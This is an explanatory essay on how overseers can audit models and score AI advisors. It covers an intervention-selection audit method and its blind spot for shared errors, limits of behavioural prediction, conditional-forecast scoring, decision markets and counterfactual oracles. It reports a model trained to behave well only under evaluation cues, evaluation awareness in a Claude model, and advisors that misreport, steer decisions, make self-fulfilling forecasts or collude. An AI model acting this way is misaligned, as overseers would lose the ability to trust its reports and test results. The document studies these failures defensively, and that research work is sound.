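### A lower bound for any learner that only observes

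A better training method could not have solved the problem without further assumptions. Khanzadeh and colleagues prove a lower bound on the error of any learner that sees only observed data, using the same idea as Emadi's argument that more recorded data cannot distinguish models that fit it equally well. Suppose two rules fit the data perfectly but disagree on a share *d* of the possible edits. The learner gives the same answers whichever rule is true, so its error rates under the two rules add up to at least *d*, and the larger is at least *d*/2.

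In a simpler version of the task, where every digit is pure red or pure green, one can work out *d* by hand. Each of the three digits can be recoloured or swapped, which gives six single edits. The two edits to the digit that the pointer does not select leave the label unchanged under both rules. Recolouring the selected digit changes the label only under the hue rule, and swapping it changes the label only under the shape rule, so the rules disagree on both edits. They also disagree on both edits to the pointer if the other two digits differ in size, which happens about half the time. On average, the rules disagree on three of the six edits, so *d* is 50% and no learner can guarantee an error below 25%.

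A learner could get an error rate of 25% under either rule by tossing a coin wherever the two conflict. The ordinary networks instead followed the hue rule, so they were wrong on 50% of the edits under the shape rule and would have been almost perfect if hue had been the real rule.

The bound falls as the data include more combinations of causes. Some combinations are missing only because the sample is small, and more records will eventually supply them. Others never occur under the conditions in which people collect the data, so the bound stays above zero however many records they collect.

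### Testing where the candidates disagree

Since observation cannot choose between the rules, someone has to intervene, and experiments cost money or carry risks. Khanzadeh and colleagues call their method for choosing them Interventional Separation Selection (ISS). It has four steps:

1. Keep every candidate model that fits the records.
2. Among the allowed interventions, find the cheapest one for which at least two of the remaining candidates predict different results. This is a separating intervention.
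3. Run it and discard every candidate that predicted the wrong result.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until no allowed intervention within a chosen cost limit separates the remaining candidates.

The cost of an intervention measures how far it departs from what people have already observed. In the digit task, it is 0.3 for changing a hue by 0.3 and 1 for swapping a digit.

When ISS stops, it certifies that all the remaining candidates correctly predict every allowed intervention within the cost limit, including those that nobody ran. If one of the original candidates is true, accurate results can never eliminate it. By the time ISS stops, all the remaining candidates make the same predictions within the limit, so they all match the true one. The overseer doesn't have to narrow the list to the true candidate.

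Adding a fourth advisor, D, to the three from the drug example shows how this works. D thinks the drug helps fit patients and does nothing for unfit ones. D's threshold for recovery is 0.3 + 0.4HX, which equals 0.3 + 0.4X in the records, so D fits the table as well as the others.

| Advisor | Recovery if everyone takes the drug | Recovery if nobody does | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 30% | +40 points |
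| B | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| C | 35% | 65% | −30 points |
| D | 50% | 30% | +20 points |

Suppose that giving the drug to a random group of patients carries a penalty of 1 and withholding it from a random group carries a penalty of 2, because some of those patients want it. Suppose also that B is right. ISS starts with the intervention that has the lower penalty, which is giving the drug. Half the patients who receive it recover, which eliminates A and C.

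If the cost limit is 1, ISS stops there. B and D both correctly predict that half the patients would recover if everyone took the drug. But the overseer still doesn't know whether the drug works, because B predicts that half would recover without it and D predicts only 30%. If the limit is 2, the hospital then withholds the drug from a second group. Half of them recover too, which eliminates D. If A had been right, the first intervention would have eliminated all the others and made the second unnecessary, so the number of experiments depends on their results as well as on the list of candidates.

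This example treats each recovery rate as exact. In practice, a hospital would need about 385 patients for the measured rate to fall within 5 percentage points of a true rate of 50% in 95% of trials. A version of ISS for inexact answers keeps every candidate that comes close enough to the measured result. Its guarantee assumes a firm limit on the measurement error. The error from randomly sampling patients has no such limit, so a hospital's certificate could hold only with a certain probability.

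ISS also has to account for every candidate model that fits the records, because any two it left out could still disagree. In the digit task with continuous hues, infinitely many candidates fit, so Khanzadeh and colleagues used optimisation software to find the highest and lowest output that any remaining candidate could predict for each intervention. If the two outputs differ by no more than a chosen tolerance, no pair of candidates can disagree by more than that. This worked for their networks, but deciding in general whether a separating intervention exists within a cost limit is NP-complete, which means no known method is fast on every large case.

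Inspecting a system sometimes takes fewer steps than intervening on it. If a lamp lights when any of ten switches is on or when there is a short circuit, and all ten switches are on, testing for a short circuit by intervention requires turning off all ten. Opening the casing would also reveal it, in one step. Khanzadeh and colleagues prove that this advantage has no upper limit, since the lamp could have any number of switches. But inspection cannot settle every disagreement. Advisors A and B both expect 70% of fit patients who took the drug to recover, so confirming that such a patient is fit does not help choose between them.

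### An audit of eighteen networks

Khanzadeh and colleagues tried ISS on 18 networks with an unusually simple design. A separate part of the network reduces each digit to one number between −1 and 1. If the pointer's number is positive, the network uses the right digit's number to compute its output, and otherwise it uses the left digit's. The candidates all share this design but differ in how each digit's number depends on its shape and hue.

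The researchers trained nine networks on the task using pictures in which hue matched size in 100%, 90% or 50% of cases and was random in the rest. They trained six others to use a known mixture of shape and hue. The last three had a hidden flaw, so every candidate model of them was wrong.

Held-out accuracy was misleading about what the first nine networks had learned. The three trained with hue always matching size relied on hue and scored 100%. The three whose training pictures had a random hue half the time scored 98.7%, because they relied on shape, and handwriting is sometimes ambiguous. An overseer who wanted a network that recognises digits, and picked the one with the highest accuracy, would have chosen one that relied on hue.

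The researchers audited each network on ten pictures, with a cost limit of 0.5. For the fifteen networks without the flaw, ISS used an average of 13.6 interventions per picture, out of about 212 allowed. The networks that relied on hue needed 7.6, while those trained with the most random hues needed 21.1. A shape-based network gives somewhat different numbers for different handwriting, so the records constrain the candidates less.

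| How the next intervention is chosen | Average total cost per picture |
|---|---|
| Cheapest separating intervention (ISS) | 4.0 |
| Random separating intervention | 5.3 |
| Random allowed intervention | 33.9 |

All three methods stop under the same condition, so they have the same guarantee. Most of the savings come from skipping interventions on which the candidates already agree. Choosing the remaining intervention that uses the fewest resources saves a little more.

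To check the certificates, the researchers ran every allowed intervention on every network. For 96% of the pictures, the candidates included the truth, and every certificate was correct in 1,728 runs covering different cost limits and ways of choosing interventions. For the remaining pictures, the candidates did not include the truth because a digit's number fell outside the range the researchers had estimated from other pictures, and 12% of the certificates were wrong.

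In the version with pure red and green digits, each digit's number depends on shape, colour, both together or either one, which makes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 candidates. With a limit of two changes per intervention, ISS never needed more than six edits to a picture. No method can guarantee fewer, because each result has two possible values and can at best halve the list, and it takes six halvings to get from 64 candidates to one.

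These conditions are favourable because the researchers knew the networks' design and could find each digit's number in one place. In most neural networks, the information about a digit is spread over many units, so an auditor would first have to find it. Each certificate also covers only one picture and the edits within a set limit. The remaining candidates can still disagree about edits beyond that limit.

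### Errors that every candidate shares

In the three flawed networks, which Khanzadeh and colleagues call bypass networks, the pointer's number has no effect on the output. A second, hidden part of the network selects the digit based on the pointer's hue. The number also depends on the hue and agrees with the hidden part on every observed picture, so the candidates fit the records perfectly. But every candidate includes the false assumption that the pointer's number controls the choice of digit.

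When the auditor could only edit pictures, all the certificates were correct despite the flaw. The candidates misrepresented the network's inner workings but could still describe how it responds to edits. When the auditor could also intervene inside the network to set the pointer's number directly, 97% of the certificates issued with a cost limit of 1 were void, meaning that they contained false predictions about allowed interventions. ISS still stopped as usual and gave no sign of a problem.

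ISS runs an intervention only if the candidates disagree about its result. All of them wrongly predicted that changing the pointer's number would switch the output to the other digit, so ISS did not test that prediction. This shared error can also corrupt ISS's other conclusions. In one run on the simpler task, ISS changed the pointer's number to learn about the left digit, but the network kept using the right digit. Because every candidate predicted the switch, ISS treated the unchanged output as evidence about the left digit and certified a false account of it.

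The advisors on the drug could share an error in the same way. Suppose the hospital is also considering a double dose, and A, B, C and D all say that doubling makes no difference, so ISS will never test it. If the double dose is poisonous, the hospital will end up with a single advisor who has passed every test and gives dangerous advice. The four advisors' agreement would be good evidence if they had reached it independently, but not if they all relied on the same mistaken textbook.

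Khanzadeh and colleagues tested a remedy that sets aside some experiments for random checks. After ISS had finished, they ran up to twenty allowed interventions chosen at random, including ones on which the remaining candidates agreed. These checks refuted 69% of the void certificates. Choosing every intervention at random from the start exposed the flaw in 97% of runs, but took about three times as much experimentation as ISS.

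Random checks are most likely to miss a shared error when it affects few interventions. If the remaining candidates are wrong about a fraction *r* of the allowed interventions, *n* random checks will find an error with probability of about 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ.

| Share of interventions predicted wrongly | Chance that 20 checks find an error | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | about 30 |
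| 5% | 64% | about 60 |
| 1% | 18% | about 300 |

If a rare error could be disastrous, as with the double dose, an overseer should not rely on random sampling to find it. The overseer could test the most dangerous action directly, even though the advisors agree about it, or look for another advisor that does not make the shared assumption. One extra candidate in which the pointer's number has no effect would have created a disagreement, which ISS could then have tested.

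### Predicting an agent from its behaviour

ISS requires experimenting on the network. An overseer of an AI agent, a system that chooses its own actions, may have only records of the agent's past behaviour. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how much an overseer can predict from these records about what the agent will do in a new environment.

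They assume that the agent acts as if it had an internal causal model and chose the action with the highest expected score according to that model. They also assume that the agent is grounded, meaning its model correctly predicts the effects of each action in the setting where people have observed the agent. Finally, they assume that the observer can see the score the agent is trying to maximise and has records of what happened after each available action. The internal model is a mathematical description of the agent's behaviour, so the argument doesn't require finding such a model inside the agent.

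The example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. Blood pressure also affects whether a patient does well. The overseer wants to use the AI for patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at a particular level. In the records, 40% of patients had that level anyway. Of these, everyone who received treatment 1 did well, and so did half of those who received treatment 0.

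The records don't show how the other 60% would do at that blood pressure, so the agent's model could contain any answer. Treatment 1 could help anywhere from 40% of patients to all of them, and treatment 0 anywhere from 20% to 80%. These ranges follow from the same reasoning as Manski's bounds on the effect of the hospital's drug. Because the two ranges overlap, the overseer can't rule out either choice. Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models that match the records exactly. In one, treatment 1 helps 80% of the new patients and treatment 0 helps 20%. In the other, treatment 0 helps 80% and treatment 1 helps 40%. Two agents with these models would have the same record but choose different treatments.

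If the new conditions were common in the records, the overseer could sometimes predict the choice. Suppose 80% of patients already had the relevant blood pressure and, as before, all of them did well on treatment 1 and half did well on treatment 0. Treatment 1 would then help between 80% and 100% of the new patients, and treatment 0 between 40% and 60%. Any agent that satisfied the assumptions would choose treatment 1.

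The observer also has to know how the setting will change. Bellot and colleagues prove that if the observer knows only that something will affect patients' blood pressure, and not how, no record of behaviour can rule out any action. Information about the new setting can help but may not be enough. In one version of the example, the AI moves to a group of older patients, 90% of whom have the blood pressure in question, and their bound for this case still doesn't rule out either treatment.

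Relaxing the assumptions widens the ranges. The table below gives the lowest advantage each treatment might have over the other, according to the agent's model, when the second drug fixes blood pressure. The overseer can be sure the agent will prefer a treatment only if that treatment's figure is above zero.

| What the overseer assumes | Treatment 1 over 0 | Treatment 0 over 1 |
|---|---|---|
| All the original assumptions | −0.40 | −0.80 |
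| The agent's model is slightly inaccurate | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The agent has its own measure of health, which usually agrees with the recorded one | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| The agent's own measure has no known relation to the recorded one | −1 | −1 |

In the third row, the agent's measure counts a patient as healthy at least 90% of the time when the recorded measure does. In the last row, we can't infer anything about the agent's choice from the records, because −1 is the lowest possible value. This limits the use of the bounds for safety, because they are most informative about the agents that give the least cause for concern. An overseer who suspects that an agent has learned a different goal from the one its trainers intended can't assume that the two goals are closely related.

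Some questions about an agent's beliefs remain open even under the original assumptions. One is whether the agent believes that a decision would have worked out differently for a person from another social group. Bellot and colleagues show that the range of possible answers always has width 1 and includes zero, like the range for the drug's effect. An overseer can therefore never establish from behaviour alone that the agent regards its own decisions as unfair in this sense.

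Experiments on the agent could narrow some of these ranges. But an agent may behave differently if it notices it is being tested, so testing itself changes the conditions.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves that if an agent's behaviour can depend on signs of being tested, passing any finite set of tests shows only that it belongs to a class of agents that pass under those conditions. Some members of that class may behave differently elsewhere. Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model to comply when a prompt contained explicit signs of an evaluation. It behaved differently when prompts with the same meaning lacked those signs. The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce such a model, but not that companies have released one.

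An agent that always behaves well and one that behaves well only when tested are observationally equivalent in any test that both recognise. To tell them apart, an overseer would have to change the signs of testing while keeping the task the same, as Khanzadeh and colleagues changed a digit's hue but not its shape. Santos-Grueiro argues that overseers will also need evidence from inside the model. The bypass networks show that such evidence can mislead. In the simpler version of the task, the pointer's number gave the correct size for 99% of the digits whose colour didn't match their size. An auditor who looked only at that number would have concluded that the network relied on the pointer's shape, when the output depended on its colour.

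A model can notice that it is being tested without changing what it does. Anthropic looked for a connection between awareness of being tested and behavior in Claude Mythos 5.2 by having an AI investigator examine the model's internal states during audits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes figures from the company's report showing that this awareness was connected to a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts. Cheema points out that the report gives little indication of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

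## Conditional forecasts: scoring predictions about actions not taken

An AI agent that recognises a test can change what an overseer learns from the test. An advisor's forecasts can also change what the overseer learns, even when nobody is testing the advisor, because they influence which action the overseer takes and therefore which forecasts anyone can check.

Suppose an overseer asks for a conditional forecast for each possible action, predicting what will happen if the overseer takes it. The overseer then takes the action that looks best and observes the result, which can test only the forecast for that action. According to *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012), this is why the usual way of rewarding accuracy fails when forecasts guide a decision.

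### How a score for accuracy can reward bad advice

The usual way to score forecasts is with a proper scoring rule, a formula under which an advisor gets the best expected score by reporting its true probabilities, as long as the report doesn't affect the outcome. One example is the log score, the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened. Scores closer to zero are better. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecast of 70% scores −0.611 on average, while 60% scores −0.632 and 80% scores −0.639.

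Honesty gives the best score for any one event, but some events are easier to forecast than others. An honest forecast scores −0.693 on average for a fair coin flip, and −0.562 for an event with a 25% chance. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm built an example on this difference in 2010, which Hudson retells in *Joint Scoring Rules* (2025). In the example, one action succeeds 50% of the time and another 25% of the time, and the overseer takes whichever has the higher forecast.

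| Advisor's forecasts | Action taken | Success rate | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 25% (honest) | First | 50% | −0.693 |
| 20% and 25% | Second | 25% | −0.562 |

The false forecast of 20% doesn't lower the advisor's score, because the overseer never takes the first action. The overseer checks only the 25% forecast, which is correct. After many such decisions, the advisor would have a flawless record, but the overseer would have had half as many successes as it could have. An overseer that compared this advisor with an honest one by their scores would keep the dishonest one.

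Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring rule avoids the problem if the overseer always takes the action with the best forecast. A rule is symmetric if it treats all outcomes alike, whether good or bad. Such rules are convenient because the overseer doesn't have to put a value on every outcome.

Here the advisor lied only about the action that the overseer rejected. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) proves that if overseers may turn forecasts into actions in any way they like, the usual scoring rules can't guarantee an honest forecast even for the action taken. Suppose a hospital operates only if the forecast chance of a cure is at least 95%, because the operation is painful, and otherwise gives a drug that cures half of its patients. The operation cures 94%. If the advisor reports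 94%, the hospital gives the drug, and the advisor's forecast for the drug is scored, averaging −0.693. If it reports 95%, the hospital operates and the advisor averages −0.228, almost as good as the −0.227 that an honest forecast for the operation would get.

Thresholds like this are common for good reason. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) finds that a sharp threshold is the best rule for the overseer among those that approve an action once the forecast is high enough, but that it also gives advisors a reason to misreport.

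An AI advisor could behave this way without anyone intending it. Training on historical records doesn't directly reward steering, because forecasts can't affect what has already happened. But Hudson points out that a model might search for the forecast with the best expected score, or developers might keep whichever models score best in use. A model trained only on history might also continue to pursue accuracy when its forecasts can affect outcomes.

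### Random actions and payment by results

Yiling Chen, Ian Kash and colleagues showed in 2011 that an overseer can restore honesty by giving every action some chance of being taken and dividing each score by the probability with which it took the action. In Othman and Sandholm's example, the overseer could take the better-looking action 90% of the time and the other 10%, then divide the score by 0.9 if it took the first or 0.1 if it took the second.

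| Average score | Honest | First action understated as 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Log score | −0.680 | −0.598 |
| Log score divided by the action's probability | −1.255 | −1.479 |

After the division, the score for a forecast about an action that the overseer takes one time in ten counts ten times as much when the overseer takes it. Each forecast therefore counts once on average, whatever the overseer prefers, so the advisor gains nothing by influencing the choice.

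In this example, randomising lowers the success rate from 50% to 47.5%. The overseer can use smaller probabilities, but then it learns about the rejected action more slowly, and the rare scores that count become very large. Hudson adds that people often can't commit to taking a sufficiently bad action at random, and may not know the exact probabilities of their choices.

A simpler version is to set aside 5% of decisions, choose the action in those by coin toss, and score only them. The advisor must give its forecasts before anyone knows which decisions are set aside. Its forecasts then have no influence on the scored actions, so an ordinary proper scoring rule works without division. The success rate falls only to 49.4%, but 95% of the outcomes are no longer scored.

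In 2020, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer studied a different remedy, rewarding the advisor in proportion to how well things turn out for the decision-maker. If each success earns one point, the honest advisor in the example averages 0.5 points and the dishonest one 0.25. This gives the overseer the right action but not the right probabilities, since forecasts of 90% and 10% would earn as much as 50% and 25%. The overseer must also assign a value to every outcome, which the symmetric rules did not require. Hudson warns that an action might change what the decision-maker values or its ability to report those values.

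Boeken and colleagues show how to get the advisor to report its true probability for the chosen action. If the overseer knows that the expected values of any two actions differ by more than some amount, it can add to the advisor's reward a proper score that is too small to outweigh that difference. For example, if it knows that the gap exceeds 0.2, it can add 0.2 times a proper score that runs from 0 to 1. The advisor still loses reward by steering the overseer to the worse action, and now also loses reward by misreporting the better action's chance of success.

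They also suggest directly removing the reward for predictable outcomes. An overseer that has seen several results of the same action can estimate how unpredictable they were and subtract that from the penalty. Both advisors in Othman and Sandholm's example would then get a perfect score, so the dishonest one would neither gain nor lose by lying.

All these remedies assume that the advisor cares only about its payment. If it also benefits from one of the actions, as a drug company's expert might, the payment has to outweigh that benefit too. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) develops scoring rules for such cases.

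### Scoring advisors against each other

Hudson's own remedy uses two or more advisors. Each receives its proper score minus the average score of the others, so the rewards always add up to zero. For each action, the overseer considers only the most favourable forecast, then takes the action that looks best.

Suppose two advisors in Othman and Sandholm's example both report 25% for the second action.

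| Forecasts for the first action | Action taken | One advisor's score | The other's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | First | 0 | 0 |
| 20% and 50% | First | −0.223 | +0.223 |
| 20% and 20% | Second | 0 | 0 |

The second action is still easier to forecast, but that no longer helps either advisor, because it raises both scores equally. If both advisors understate the first action, either can gain 0.223 by reporting truthfully instead.

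Hudson's theorem is about equilibria, sets of forecasts where no advisor can gain by changing only its own forecasts. If all the advisors know the true probabilities, then in every equilibrium the overseer takes the action it would have chosen with full knowledge, and every advisor forecasts that action honestly. It is always an equilibrium for every advisor to forecast all the actions honestly.

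The idea of the proof is easiest to see with two advisors. Either can guarantee itself a score of zero by copying the other, and the scores add up to zero, so in equilibrium both expect zero. Suppose one advisor has overstated a poor action so much that the overseer takes it. The other can report the truth about that action without changing the decision, because the overseer looks only at the higher forecast. It would then expect a positive score, which contradicts the equilibrium. Suppose instead that one advisor has understated the best action. The other can report the truth, which is enough to make the overseer take that action, and would again expect a positive score. Neither kind of lie can therefore occur in equilibrium.

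Hudson gives the example of an intensive care unit where some patients have a 90% chance of dying, which extra care would reduce to 20%. A single advisor gets its best score by forecasting a 90% death rate without extra care and a higher rate with it. The unit then withholds the care, and 90% of the patients die, exactly as forecast. The advisor's average log score is −0.325, compared with −0.500 for honest forecasts. With two advisors and zero-sum scoring, honesty becomes optimal and the unit gives the care.

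Hudson also proves that any symmetric rule that achieves this must be zero-sum in essentially the same way, so developers are unlikely to get honest conditional forecasts by accident.

Hudson tested the scheme by training neural networks in an artificial setting with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the circumstances. The training deliberately rewarded the networks for influencing the decision. Networks trained without zero-sum scoring became the most accurate about the actions taken, but their accuracy across all actions improved early and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum scoring, accuracy and results both kept rising. In a second experiment, Hudson started with networks that had already learned to manipulate. Zero-sum training against a slightly different version of the same network eliminated this behavior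 faster and more fully than just removing the reward for it. These results are encouraging, but they come from a toy setting.

The assumption that every advisor knows the true probabilities is important. Suppose both advisors know that one action succeeds 50% of the time. Another succeeds 30% of the time, but only the first advisor knows this, and the second believes the figure is 5%. If both report honestly, the overseer takes the better action and both score zero. If the first advisor instead reports 51% for the worse action, the overseer takes it, and the first advisor wins by 0.23 on average, because its forecast is far too high but its rival's is even further off. An advisor with private information can therefore gain by steering the overseer towards the action its rival understands least. Hudson's networks did well even when their predictions differed slightly, and Hudson leaves the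 case of advisors with different information to further work.

The advisors could also collude. If both report 20% for the first action in Othman and Sandholm's example, they score zero, just as they would if both were honest. Two advisors with an outside reason to favor the second action could therefore agree on this lie without lowering their scores. Each would have an incentive to break the agreement, but two copies of one model might keep to it anyway.

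### Honest reports and correct beliefs

Scoring can encourage an advisor to report what it believes, but it can't supply the evidence the advisor needs to form a correct belief. Advisors A and B in the drug example could both be sincere, and the hospital's records would fit both of their accounts under any payment scheme. Hudson's theorem avoids this difficulty by assuming that the advisors know the truth. For forecasts that guide a choice, Boeken and colleagues likewise assume that the action and the outcome have no hidden common cause.

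Choosing actions at random removes the advisor's reason to steer the overseer. It also produces the data the advisor lacked, because it is a small randomised trial. A hospital that chose the treatment at random for 5% of its patients would have to treat about 720 patients to get the 36 or so randomised cases needed to decide between A and B. The hospital could not use this method for an action too dangerous to try even once.

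An honest and accurate forecast can also mislead if the reader doesn't know which action it assumes. *2-Step Agent* (Nyberg, Tugnoli and colleagues, 2026) describes a doctor whose software predicts that a cancer patient has two months to live. If the software learned from patients who had received very little treatment, aggressive treatment might help. If it learned from patients who had received the strongest treatment available, the doctor should probably spare this patient the suffering that treatment causes. In the paper's simulations, one mistaken belief about which treatments the software had learned from could make a perfectly rational user do worse with the software than without it.

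### When taking the action is itself a clue

Even a forecast that names the action can be ambiguous. "If the board fires the chief executive" might mean that the board chooses to fire the executive, or that someone forces it to. The forecasts for these two cases differ when the board knows something the advisor doesn't.

Suppose half of all companies are healthy and half are in trouble, and only their boards know which. Also suppose that replacing the chief executive raises the share price by $10 in either kind.

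| Company | Boards that fire | Share price if kept | Share price if fired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 20% | $100 | $110 |
| In trouble | 80% | $60 | $70 |

Of the companies that fire their chief executive, four in five are in trouble, so their average share price afterwards is $78. Of the companies that keep their chief executive, four in five are healthy, and their average is $92. An advisor that forecasts $78 and $92 is honest and accurate, but anyone who reads the forecasts as effects will conclude that firing lowers the share price by $14. Firing actually raises the average by $10, because it would be $90 if every company fired its chief executive and $80 if none did.

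A proper scoring rule doesn't correct this mistake. Among companies whose boards fire the chief executive, a forecast of $90 will be $12 too high on average and will score worse than a forecast of $78. The rule therefore favours the forecast for companies that choose the action over the interventional one.

### The argument over decision markets

In 1999, the economist Robin Hanson proposed that organisations use betting markets to choose between actions. To decide whether to fire the chief executive, for example, a company's board would compare prices in two markets where people bet on the company's share price. All bets in the first market would be cancelled if the chief executive stayed, and all bets in the second would be cancelled if the board fired them. Hanson calls the use of such markets for government "futarchy".

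In 2025 the blogger Dynomight argued in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that these prices reflect what accompanies an action instead of what it causes, as in the example of the boards. Dynomight uses two coins to argue that the problem remains even if the market makes the decision, so that no board can act on private knowledge. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B is a trick coin that always lands the same way, and there is a 59% chance that it always lands heads. People trade contracts on each coin, and the organiser flips the coin with the higher price. Contracts on that coin pay $1 if it lands heads, and bets on the other coin are cancelled.

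Coin A is the better choice, but traders will pay more for B if they expect to learn which kind of coin B is before the market closes. Someone who buys a B contract for 90 cents gains 10 cents if B turns out to be the heads coin. If B turns out to be the tails coin, the contract's price collapses, the organiser flips A, and the buyer gets the 90 cents back. When a user of the forecasting site Manifold set up this market and planned to reveal B's type a day before the close, the price of B rose to 90%, according to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*.

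Dynomight also proved that changing the payouts can't solve the problem as long as bets are cancelled when the action isn't taken. Two traders might agree about everything that would happen if the market approves an action, but disagree about what it would do in cases where the market rejects it. Their beliefs about those cases don't affect their expected payouts, as with Othman and Sandholm's advisor, so they will offer the same price.

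Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, agreed that the coin prices were badly biased but disputed how much this matters. The bias arises only when new information appears after people set prices and someone then uses it to make the decision. Hanson advised letting insiders trade, announcing the time of the decision just beforehand, and using the prices at that moment. If nobody knows when the right time will be, the market can include "wait" as an option. One reader of Dynomight's post made the related point that, when market prices determine the decision, overpaying for an action is safe only while the action looks unlikely, because a buyer who pushes the price high enough to bring it about bears any loss from overpaying.

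Hanson seems right that good design can remove much of the bias. But the conditions for this are hard to meet, and the boards in the example meet them only if they share what they know. An overseer reading a conditional forecast should therefore ask who will make the decision and what that person will know by then.

Random decisions are the other remedy that both sides recognise. In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson suggests randomly rejecting 5% of the changes the market would otherwise have approved. Suppose 5% of the boards that want to fire their chief executive are randomly overruled. The average price among all companies that keep their chief executive falls only from $92 to about $91, so comparing it with the $78 average among companies that fire theirs is still misleading. The overruled companies average $68, and comparing them with the companies that went ahead gives the true effect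 of $10. As one of Hanson's readers pointed out, the bets therefore have to depend on the random rejection, not merely on whether the chief executive stays.

*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* raises two objections to these remedies. One is that traders can produce the bias themselves. If they believe that a market would approve an expensive bronze statue only when the economy is strong, they will treat approval as a sign of prosperity, and the market may approve the statue even though it wastes money. This is plausible while traders are unsure what the others know, but less convincing at the moment of decision, when everyone can see the price and learns little more from the approval.

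The second objection is that random settlement makes manipulation cheap. Suppose a coin toss decides 1% of cases, bets count only in those cases, and officials follow the higher price in 80% of the rest. A contractor that bids up its own price can win the contract in about 79% of cases while risking its money in only 0.5%, so it could afford to stake about 160 times what the contract is worth. Honest traders have little reason to bet against it, since their money would be tied up and probably earn nothing. An organiser could reduce that cost by running many markets at once, announcing that only one will count, and letting people bet the same money in all of them. The contractor's incentive would remain, so the overseer would still have to watch for traders with a stake in the decision.

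Evidence from real organisations is thin. The same post cites a market in which Ford's employees bet on how much customers would like new car features if Ford tested them. Features that traded at low and middling prices did worse than those prices implied. Employees may have assumed that any feature managers chose to test must have some merit. But Ford may have cancelled some of the bets on these features, which would make the figures unreliable.

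### Forecasts that change their own outcome

Each forecast so far has named an action, but many forecasts only state what will happen. If people act on such a forecast, they may change the outcome, which researchers call performative prediction. The change can make the forecast more or less accurate. *Prediction performativity and potential outcomes* describes people whose high forecast risk of unemployment helps keep them out of work, and pneumonia patients whose low forecast risk misleads doctors about who needs care.

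Sometimes no correct forecast exists. Suppose Hudson's intensive care unit asks for a single number, the patient's chance of dying, and gives extra care if it is above 70%. A forecast above 70% lowers the real risk to 20%, while a forecast of 70% or less leaves it at 90%, so every forecast is wrong. A forecast of 70% gets the best score because it is the closest the advisor can get to 90% without triggering extra care. Training an advisor to get the best possible score would therefore produce the higher death rate.

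In other cases, several forecasts would be accurate if made, and the advisor's choice between them determines what happens. Suppose a bank has a 30% chance of failing if the advisor forecasts 30%, but a forecast of 99% would start a panic and make failure 99% likely. Both forecasts would be accurate, but their average log scores would be −0.611 and −0.056, so the advisor gets a better score by giving the forecast that makes the bank much more likely to fail.

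Conditional forecasts avoid this problem when a forecast affects the outcome only through the action. Once the unit has decided to give extra care, the patient's risk is 20% whatever the advisor predicted. Boeken and colleagues prove that, when only the causal diagram is known, this condition is necessary and sufficient to guarantee that a correct forecast exists. The condition fails if the forecast affects the outcome in another way, for example if a patient hears it and gives up. The difficulty that this section began with also returns, because the advisor can influence which action the overseer takes.

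### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, proposed another way to stop an AI system from benefiting from its influence. His design, called the counterfactual oracle, only answers questions. Occasionally a random process hides an answer until the outcome is known. The system is trained only on these hidden answers, so its best strategy is to predict what will happen if nobody reads its answer.

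This would work well in the intensive care unit. Suppose the random process hides one forecast in a hundred, and the unit gives those patients its ordinary care. Their risk is 90%, so the system learns to answer 90%. It gives the same answer for the other patients because it can't predict which answers will stay hidden. The staff read the visible forecasts and provide the extra care. About 21% of all patients die, compared with 90% when the system gives its highest-scoring answer of 70%. In the bank example, a hidden forecast can't start a panic, so the system would answer 30%.

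The method is slow, since only one case in a hundred provides training. It can also fail if information about a hidden answer gets out. Rubi and Johannes, in a post on the Alignment Forum, point out that people who want an answer will probably ask again in different words, and the second answer may not be hidden. Two companies might also each ask their own oracle about the price of computer chips. Hiding one company's answer would not stop people from acting on the other's, so the oracles could still settle on a self-fulfilling forecast.

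The oracle is also limited to predicting what happens when nobody acts on its answer. The unit can learn from a 90% forecast that a patient is in danger, but not that extra care would reduce the risk to 20%. To train the oracle to predict the risk under extra care as well, the unit would have to choose between ordinary and extra care at random whenever it hid a forecast.

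## Language models as causal advisers

The hospital in the last example could learn the effect of extra care only by giving it to some patients at random. But if another hospital has already run that trial, a language model's training data may include the report. Language models learn from text, which describes experiments as well as ordinary observations, so the limits on learning from recorded data may not apply to them in the same way.

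*Causal Parrots* (2023) argues that language models repeat statements about causal relations rather than working them out. A researcher who has only measurements needs a method for inferring causes, and the assumptions it relies on, to learn that altitude affects temperature and not the reverse. A language model can instead learn the answer from Wikipedia. It will also learn Wikipedia's mistakes, which may explain why models answer some causal questions correctly and others wrongly. *Do LLMs Act as Repositories of Causal Knowledge?* (2024) describes an early test in which GPT-3 and two other models of its time did fairly poorly at matching known causal links. They improved somewhat when researchers added the true facts to the data, as expected if the models were recalling causal links.

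But recall may be all an overseer needs. *Causal Parrots* points out that training text already contains the results of physics experiments. The causal hierarchy theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns records of the action and the outcome with no further assumptions. A report that doctors assigned the drug by coin toss, and that half of each group recovered, includes information missing from those records and would favour Advisor B over Advisor A. Emadi notes that a system that looks up documents can also break the tie if it finds a valid report of an experiment.

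Knowing that people took the drug before they recovered rules out a model in which recovery leads people to take it. But this doesn't help us choose between A and B, because they agree on the order of events. A description of how doctors prescribe the drug might help. If the hospital's guidelines reserve it for patients strong enough to tolerate it, B's account becomes more plausible.

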